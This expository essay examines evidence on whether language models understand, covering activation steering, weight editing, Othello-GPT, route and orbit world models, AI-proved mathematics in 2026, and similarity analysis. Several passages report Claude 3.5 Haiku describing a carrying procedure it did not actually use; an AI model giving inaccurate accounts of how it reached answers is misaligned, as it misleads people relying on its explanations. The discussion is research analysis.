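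Plausibility may distort language models' judgements of logical validity because the models have not fully separated the two concepts, rather than because one mechanism overpowers another. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examined models including Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, which are much larger than GPT-2 Medium. The pattern of activations that marks an argument as valid was very similar to the one that marks a statement as plausible. The more similar the patterns, the more strongly plausibility distorted the models' judgements of validity. Adding the plausibility pattern to a model's activations could also change those judgements.

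The error can be corrected, whatever its cause. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that adjusting models' activations while they judged arguments reduced the influence of plausibility and improved their accuracy. The models must therefore already have contained information about validity that they were not using well. People make the same kind of error, which psychologists call belief bias. They accept an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion.

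### Separating narrow from general weights

Each of these studies follows one task. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model as a whole contains both narrow and general machinery. They divided its weights according to how widely the model uses them. Their main language model was OLMo-2, which has seven billion weights.

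The method relies on the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Slightly changing a combination of weights that the model uses for many kinds of text worsens predictions almost everywhere, so the average loss rises sharply. If the combination matters only for one memorized passage, the change may ruin the prediction of that passage but barely affects the average. The researchers estimated this sensitivity, known as the curvature of the loss, for many combinations of weights. They then removed those with the lowest curvature from three of the model's layers and tested the model again.

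| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Recitation and logical reasoning evidently depend largely on different weights. Recalling facts falls between the two, and how common a fact is also matters. Accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

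More surprisingly, the edited model could still set up a mathematics problem but could no longer do the final sum. The problem concerned three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as before the edit and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues point out that rarely used weights may hold precise and sophisticated structure, so we cannot conclude that the model merely memorized its sums. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to last digits would be an example, since they are exact and general within arithmetic but irrelevant to most text. The method therefore shows how widely a model uses a mechanism, but not how well that mechanism captures a principle.

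### The "motley mix"

Beckmann and Queloz draw on these findings to argue that language models can form concepts, connect them into facts and sometimes find the principles behind the facts. They count all three as understanding. But the same models also rely on recited passages, shortcuts and crude statistical associations. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare a model's output to the verdict of a gigantic committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

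They attribute the mixture to the models' large capacity and to training that puts little pressure on them to discard crude mechanisms that still help with prediction. People also use crude methods, but their drive to parsimony, a preference for a few principles, lets them notice when a habit of thought conflicts with a principle and overrule it.

This difference makes good performance weaker evidence of understanding, much as Mitchell and Krakauer warned, because a model can store far more separate tricks than a person can. Even when researchers have found a circuit that implements a principle, other mechanisms may outweigh it on the next question. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that whatever understanding a model has cannot justify the trust that people place in minds that rely on fewer mechanisms.

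The point about inference is sound, since the capital of Texas and the syllogisms both show that a correct answer does not always show which mechanism produced it. But the argument also depends on how disorderly the mixture of mechanisms is, and the evidence on that is weaker.

Mechanisms that run in parallel can still follow a single principle. Beckmann and Queloz cite the five circles as an example of the mixture, but all five use the same formula and differ only in the value of *k*. Mathematicians can explain why their combined output is reliable. Similarly, in ordinary addition, a good enough estimate of the sum and its exact last digit together determine the answer. Parallel mechanisms are a reason for distrust when some of them rely on a coincidence in the training data, such as a word that often appears near the right answer.

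A network may also look more disorderly than it is because researchers describe it badly. Networks learn both addition and multiplication modulo a prime number, but earlier analyses of multiplication found a dense jumble of frequencies and no tidy algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the order in which the numbers were listed. Every number except 0 in such a system is a power of one fixed number, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis put the numbers in order of their exponents, the jumble disappeared and the familiar circles emerged.

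Nobody knows how much of the apparent mess in large models would disappear in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what happens in the model. Their substitute features could also divide a computation into more pieces than the original model uses, so finding thousands of features does not show that the model has thousands of independent mechanisms.

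### What is left of the contrast with people

People are less parsimonious than the argument suggests. Someone adding 36 and 59 may add 60 and take away 1, or may remember that 6 and 9 make 15 and estimate the rest. Knowledge of the world interferes with human logic too, as belief bias shows. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but reply that people can override them. They illustrate the search for parsimony by quoting Einstein on the aims of science, which is a high standard for ordinary human thought. Many people never reconcile what they learned in physics lessons with their intuitions about moving objects.

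People can still override a shortcut. A person who works out 98 for 36 + 59 but estimates that the answer should be about 92 can notice the gap and start again. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 98 with confidence when the researchers disturbed its last-digit pathway. Within a single step, the scores combine and the highest one determines the output, and Beckmann and Queloz find only scattered signs of anything that supervises the process. If models merely overrode their shortcuts less often than people do, this would be a difference in degree.

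The number of separate mechanisms a model can store is better evidence for a difference in kind. A model can have a separate mechanism for a narrow range of cases, and it may fail outside that range on problems that a person would see as no different. The edited OLMo-2 shows how far skills can separate, since it could still reason correctly about the sheep even though its addition was impaired. But researchers caused that separation by deliberately damaging the model, and brain injuries can also separate human skills in surprising ways.

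### How far the findings reach

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The circle algorithm comes from a one-layer network, and the recent study of multiplication also used a small network. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a modest commercial model released before reasoning models became common. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

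Some of the findings probably apply to current language models, because these still compute each token by passing numbers through layers with many components, which leaves room for parallel routes. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression in models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, and individual components contributed in more complicated ways in larger models. Researchers have also studied the confusion of validity with plausibility in Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning, using prompts with and without such reasoning.

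The claim that models cannot overrule their shortcuts applies less well to reasoning models. A reasoning model can write a rough estimate, work out the sum column by column, and try again if the two results conflict. It can also write a short program to do the calculation. Each token may still come from a mixture of mechanisms, but the model can use the text it has written to check one method against another. A trace of a single token would miss this check because it takes place over many steps.

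A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a carrying procedure that it had not used. But it gave that explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce it. When a model writes its working first, the answer can depend on that working, and researchers can test whether it does by altering a line and seeing whether the answer changes.

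## Tests of whether models learn the law behind the data

Researchers can also train a network on a small artificial world whose rules they know completely, then check whether the network has learned those rules or only patterns that fit the data. A network that has learned the rules has a *world model*, an internal structure that represents the state or laws of a domain and that the network uses to produce its answers.

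### Othello without a board

The best-known test of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, one has to work out the current board from the list of past moves to know which moves are legal next.

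Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. After training, 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 93% before. Memorization cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

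They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. At best, the probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified a single disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one, so this information affects its moves.

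That probe was itself a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe might have computed the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removes most of this doubt by showing that a much simpler probe, which only adds up weighted activations, can read the board if it sorts the discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

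*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the rules is weaker than the evidence for the board. The rule for legal moves fits in one sentence, but it can also be split into 960 separate patterns, one for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. A network that had learned all of these patterns and knew the board would never make an illegal move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that researchers on the forum LessWrong described Othello-GPT's computations in 2024 as a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of rules of thumb.

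Such rules can work alongside a representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes two steps: the network updates its record of the board, then uses it to find legal moves. Either step could consist of many local rules. Othello-GPT therefore seems to understand the game in part, since it tracks the right facts but may apply hundreds of small rules to them instead of one.

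### A street map that fails after a detour

A network can also choose legal moves without tracking the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

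The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Both almost always chose a turn that existed. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91% of cases.

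A driver with a map knows that two routes to the same corner leave the same options from there. On a measure of this ability, where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers then replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table shows how often the networks still went on to complete a valid route.

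| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the second network's directions implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors cannot explain this, because directions from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

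The network trained on shortest routes had an alternative to a map that worked only when journeys went as planned. The other network had something more like partial understanding, since it coped with most detours despite its incoherent map. Its advantage probably comes from its training data, because shortest routes contain no recoveries from a wrong turn. The researchers found the same contrast in Othello. After forced moves, a network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The model that could not finish a nearly solved sliding puzzle had a similar gap in its training data.

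### From orbits to gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns the law that explains them, as Newton did. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that the planets would not move.

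Kepler could predict orbits too, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the network had learned Newton's physics. The researchers therefore examined its *inductive bias*, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. Most people who see a few points roughly in a row will draw a straight line through them, although endless curves would also fit. The method, called an inductive-bias probe, has three steps:

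1. Train the network a little further on a few examples of a new quantity that depends only on the true state of the system. For planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Record what the network predicts for cases outside those examples.
3. Repeat this with many small sets of examples, and check whether the network gives similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones.

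This method measures how the network uses what it has learned on a new task, whereas the probes used on Othello-GPT look inside the network. After training on 100 sets of 100 examples, the orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then used gravitational force as the new quantity. Newton's law gives it as

*F = Gm₁m₂/r²*

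where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In one test, the network received the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In another, it learned the strength of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems and predicted it for others. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, a method called symbolic regression. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), in which distance plays no part.

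Vafa and colleagues allowed for the fact that a light planet's path does not depend on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. In the first test they rescaled the forces on each orbit, and in the second they supplied two true forces from every orbit on which they tested the network.

A more serious difficulty is that a network could pass this test without having a compact explanatory model. For comparison, the researchers built a program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and its predictions yielded Newton's law in all five samples. The program worked by looking up the two most similar cases in its examples and combining their answers, and it contained no law. A purely associative method can therefore pass the test if someone has already sorted its cases by the right quantities. The orbit network failed because it had not organized what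 it learned around those quantities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa adds that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". The results are good evidence that this network lacked Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had only piecemeal rules of thumb, because a network that had learned Kepler's laws could also fail a test about force.

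### Kepler or Newton from the same kind of network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions are no more closely related than any other two tokens. After training, a simple probe could recover only 86% of the variation in position from the numbers representing the tokens. A network that represents position this imprecisely would struggle to calculate distance, which it needs to calculate the force.

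Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain coordinates. They also added noise to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. The predictions improved, but Newton's law still did not appear. It appeared only when they limited how far back the network could look. In Newton's physics, the last two positions are almost enough to determine the next one:

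*r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²*

Here *r(t)* is the planet's position at time *t*, Δ*t* is the time between observations and *a(t)* is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions has to compute this acceleration, whereas one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a simple probe could recover from the activations.

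| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network with the longer context made better predictions, partly because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Aiming for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's explanation. Kepler's description is also compact, so if the network in the 2025 study learned something similar, it had a workable alternative to Newton's explanation and not just a store of cases. Nobody has established that it did, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, which they trained differently.

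Their evidence for Newton's law also has limits. Every orbit in their data had a sun of the same mass, whereas the mass varied tenfold in the earlier data, so two positions would not have been enough to determine a third. They also used ordinary probes instead of testing what the networks would do with a few examples of force. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a simple combination of three successive positions, so a probe might recover the force from a network that merely held those positions. The researchers also knew the law in advance, so they knew what to restrict. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier success by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who gave their network even more help by building Newton's laws of motion into it. Still, the contrast in the table suggests that no fixed limit of this kind of network determines which description it learns.

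### What predicting the next move leaves out

When Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive-bias probe to a network trained on Othello, the network scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A network of the same design with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to predict moves did not help.

In another test, however, they trained both networks on new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. The network already trained on Othello games answered that question correctly 96% of the time, and the one that started from scratch 75%. Such a large gap suggests that the first network had learned something general about the board.

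The network was especially likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. This confusion does not make it worse at predicting one move ahead. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) looked separately at the squares that make no difference to the next legal moves. Their Othello network represented these squares less reliably than the others, but a probe could still read them better than chance.

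Rofin and colleagues traced this to the training process. An error in predicting a later move can change how the network processes earlier moves, because later predictions draw on earlier activations. The network also uses the same weights throughout the game, so a skill learned for one point is available at others. Training on next-move prediction therefore reinforces facts that matter immediately more strongly than the rest. In this case, the gap between the network and a perfect record of the board looks like a difference in degree.

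### Frontier models in unfamiliar worlds

These networks are all small and learned only games, routes or orbits. A commercial language model has learned from physics textbooks and can state Newton's law from memory. A comparable test for such a model has to use a law that it cannot recall, or disguise a familiar law so that the model does not recognize it.

Vafa and colleagues gave each of three 2025 models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Someone who suspected gravity could solve this quickly, because multiplying each force by the squared distance gives the same number. In the published example, this is about 0.0212 for the first two known values. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. The trial was small, covering five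 solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

*Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes an informal experiment in which Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of the sun and a planet like Mars, described as readings from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had considered circular orbits around the sun but not Kepler's ellipses. Panchekha concedes that the disguise may have made the task too hard. A single attempt with a misleading description is also weak evidence about models in general.

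Invented laws make a fairer test. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. Each model could run experiments before submitting a written explanation and a program to predict motion. It passed if its predictions were accurate and another language model rated its explanation highly against a guide written by experts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts, compared with 22% and 36% for GPT-5.5.

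GPT-5.5 made the more accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. So in frontier models too, better predictions don't always come with better explanations. But the passes show that these models can find and state unfamiliar laws, which none of the small networks could do.

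In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues removed even the instruction to look for a law. They placed 12 newer models in simulated rooms where they could push balls and build instruments. In 14 of the rooms, one physical law was different. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was deciding what to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, observed a ball start to move unexpectedly but continued with the tests it had already planned.

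Some of the successful runs show the kind of reasoning that the small networks lacked. In one room, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have switched to the other colour independently. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, since a swap would leave both red and a switch would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which fit a swap. The model had worked out what each explanation implied for a case it had not yet seen, which is close to Woodward's test of understanding.

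The low success rates partly reflect a strict standard. A report had to state when the law applied and to what, and experiments had to support every claim in it. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but the language model that judged the reports found none of them adequately supported. Yang and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so their figures don't show how often a person in the same room would have found the law.

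## What AI proofs in mathematics show

In 2026 AI systems proved many of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Mitchell and Krakauer's proposal would seem to imply that mathematics would remain work for people, because a system that only links particular cases should struggle with it. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases at once, and no table of checked examples can prove that a pattern holds for every whole number.

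djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Some of the year's solutions came from AI alone and others from people who relied heavily on it. The best known is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed in November with internal Claude models.

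Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found no sign that AI depends on counterexamples, a type of result that might suit a system that cannot explain anything. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers or all networks, so a long enough search could find one without revealing why the claim fails. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on these problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, with 78 counterexamples (21%) among the solutions to 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October.

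These results rule out the view that a model has only associative knowledge. A valid general proof has to connect assumptions to a conclusion, so whatever produced it can at least build such connections. But association could still guide the search for a proof, and any explanation might appear only in the finished proof.

### One algorithm for two old problems

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the distance between every two points in a network, and the standard methods take about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had brought only slight improvements, and a large body of theory rested on the assumption that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

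*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model discovered the underlying algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and found further uses for it. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous constant factors would far outweigh that saving. The result matters because it refutes the assumption that these exponents could not be lowered.

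The argument has four steps:

1. **Replace both problems with a third.** Earlier researchers had shown that a fast solution to a certain problem about triangles in networks would give fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths. They meant this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The same links work as algorithms once someone solves it.
2. **Restate the triangle problem as a count.** Imagine *N* customers, *N* shops and a much smaller number *D* of products. For a chosen set of customer–shop pairs, the task is to count the products that the customer wants and the shop sells. Each such product completes a triangle with the customer and the shop.
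3. **Multiply grids of numbers in stages.** The counts are entries in the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the trick on blocks within blocks creates a branching tree, with the multiplications at its tips. Don Coppersmith's method from 1982 works similarly, but uses an identity due to Arnold Schönhage that computes two small products together.
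4. **Prune the tree.** The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to the chosen pairs.

Pruning might have saved very little, because each pair depends on many tips. With Schönhage's identity, each pair has one tip that no other pair needs but shares its other tips with many pairs. At each branching, one of the identity's two products keeps the number of tips small, while the other increases how many pairs share a tip. Balancing these effects keeps the total low enough.

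The table shows the effect for 100 products when a tenth of all the pairs matter.

| Method | Steps, as a multiple of *N*² |
|---|---|
| Compare the lists for each chosen pair | 10 |
| Compute the counts for all pairs at once | at least 1 |
| Follow only the branches that the chosen pairs need | 0.75 |

These figures leave out constant factors, and the last one applies only if *N* is at least 10³⁶.

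Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of pruning themselves with other identities, without success. It works badly with most known ways of multiplying matrices, but with Schönhage's identity it speeds up many problems at once, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures. So the result resembles a compact explanatory model, in which one simple idea covers many cases. But it covers so many in large part because people had spent decades establishing links between the problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also chose to present the simple version. They generated slightly faster algorithms with Claude but left them out because they were much more complicated.

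### Three readings

The first reading is that the model combined broad recall with a long search. Schönhage's identity, Coppersmith's method and the links between the problems were all in print. A system that can recall the whole literature can keep trying combinations after a person has moved on. The mathematician Roman Sauer describes a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart".

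This reading makes the models less alien than they may seem. Sauer begins with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If models do the same with more tricks and for longer, they differ from mathematicians only in degree. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly, from OpenAI's figure of about three hours of computing per result, that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens. The number of possible arguments is vastly larger, so something must have steered the model towards promising ones. The model may have learned a sense of what tends to work, like a chess master's eye for a good move, or it may have grasped why a method works.

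The second reading is a grasp of why the method works. Pruning succeeds because of particular features of Schönhage's identity, and a proof that it succeeds has to use those features correctly. We would credit a mathematician who wrote such a proof with knowing why it works. That inference is less safe for a model, which may have seen in advance that the features would help, or may have tried many identities and kept the one that worked. A record of its attempts could show which happened, but OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

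The third reading is that models have a distinct way of doing mathematics. The art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao lean towards this view in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They observe that models can prove things without following human habits such as testing special cases and then generalizing. For example, the program AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad correctly, but its solutions contained redundant or inexplicable steps. The 3SUM proof is a weaker example because, however the model found it, its idea was a change to a known algorithm that specialists could explain to readers outside the field.

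Klowden and Tao place human and artificial intelligence in the same "ontological category", with many differences and complementary strengths. They compare this to the Copernican revolution, after which the Earth was seen as one planet among others. The comparison leaves room for a difference in kind, because planets belong to one category but differ in ways that no single ranking captures. They also criticize the view that machines can never truly understand. People too have uneven abilities and sometimes succeed by rote, so defenders of a special human quality may have to rely on an ever shorter list of things that AI cannot do. That list can shrink quickly. In their essay, they judged deep conjectures to be out of reach for AI working alone, and results in the following months made that judgement out of date.

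### Why a checked proof leaves understanding open

Claude also verified the main results on 3SUM and shortest paths in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant. Fermat's last theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that a model that allowed zero could "disprove" the theorem, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. This proof would pass the check even though it concerns a different claim.

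If the theorem is stated correctly, checking the proof establishes that it is true. The check can't show whether the system that wrote the proof understood it, because the checker examines only the steps. A valid proof may also explain very little. For example, Lean would accept either of two proofs that the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. One shows that the formula works for 1, and that adding the next number always turns it into the formula for the next case. This is conclusive, but it doesn't show where the formula comes from. The other pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. From 1 to 100 this gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Someone who knows the second proof can immediately adapt it to 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 298, where 50 pairs of 299 make 14,950.

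Klowden and Tao describe a "penumbra" around a proof that formal logic leaves out: why the argument works, whether it extends to other settings, and how someone might rebuild it from basic principles. Human authors tend to supply some of this. An AI system trained only to produce correct proofs might not, and could write what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight.

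Some of the year's results were proved well before humans fully understood them. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note, with a formal proof of 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, without breaks, would take more than six months. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that refutes a central assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The proof is in Lean, and the website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Neither example shows that the model failed to understand its proof. Formal proofs are long because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

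In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested against the AI companies' race to solve famous problems. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will crowd out this slower work. Their concern is with what people come to understand, so they take no position on whether the models understand anything. But a solution is no longer a sure sign of new insights, which resembles the problem with BERT's test scores.

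In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people developed over decades, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. If understanding a proof meant holding all of it in mind, nobody would understand this one either. But specialists know how its parts fit together and which matter most, and people may lack this knowledge about a new AI proof.

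### Evidence that could separate the readings

Explaining a proof is one possible test of understanding, and theoretical computer scientists have started to apply it to human authors. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, warn in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors must be human, and each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains why the problem matters, the key ideas and where the difficulties lay. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because of a poor talk.

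A similar talk from a model would be weaker evidence, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it does addition suggests. Follow-up questions would be a better test. For example, one could replace Schönhage's identity with another and ask the model which step of the proof breaks, before it can try the new identity. The model should be able to answer if it knows why pruning works, but would have to start searching again if it found the original identity by trial and error.

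Reuse of an idea elsewhere is harder to fake. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 geometry conjecture in May 2026. A week later, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The AI result therefore contained an idea that was useful beyond the original problem, though people applied it to the second one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects many such uses, some practical, if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, but notes that people could leave that work to AI as well.

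With Sauer's trick, a model applied a human idea in a new area. A sharper test would use an idea that the model had found itself. A model with fixed weights does not retain a discovery for its next task, so the experimenter would have to give it the proof and ask where else the method applies. The 3SUM result would suit this test because the method has not yet produced a faster algorithm for the version with four numbers, and nobody knows whether a similarly fast algorithm exists for finding three points on a line among *n* points in a plane. If the model picked out the promising cases and gave the right reasons, that would be evidence that it understands why the method works, whereas only being able to try each case in turn would suggest recall and search. A model that works in a distinct way might make connections that specialists would never consider and miss ones they find obvious.

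So far, there is least evidence about how well AI systems choose questions. Tao (2026) remarks in a post that anyone can generate open problems, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi, but that most would teach us nothing. The problems that AI solved in 2026 were mostly ones that mathematicians had already identified as worth solving. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them. Epoch AI's November tests of real work found that models struggled even to pick out the key findings in research. A model that understands mathematics as mathematicians do should be able to pose new questions that specialists find fruitful, while one that understands it differently might pose questions that seem pointless to specialists until someone answers them.

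## How closely the concepts of models and humans match

Two systems can compute in different ways and still draw the same distinctions. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry the one when it adds, but it tracks a number's size and last digit, both properties that people know. Researchers therefore can't tell from a strange mechanism alone whether a model's concepts differ from ours, and have to test that separately.

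### Comparing two systems through similarities

A person's idea of a robin can't be matched part by part with a model's activations for "robin", which are a list of numbers. But people and models both treat some things as more alike than others, and researchers can compare these similarities using a method called representational similarity analysis. They ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are. For a model, they compute the cosine of the angle between its activations for the two items, which is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then correlate the human similarities with the model's.

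Three animals are enough to show how it works. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Person (0 to 10) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat | 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bat and mouse | 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Robin and mouse | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

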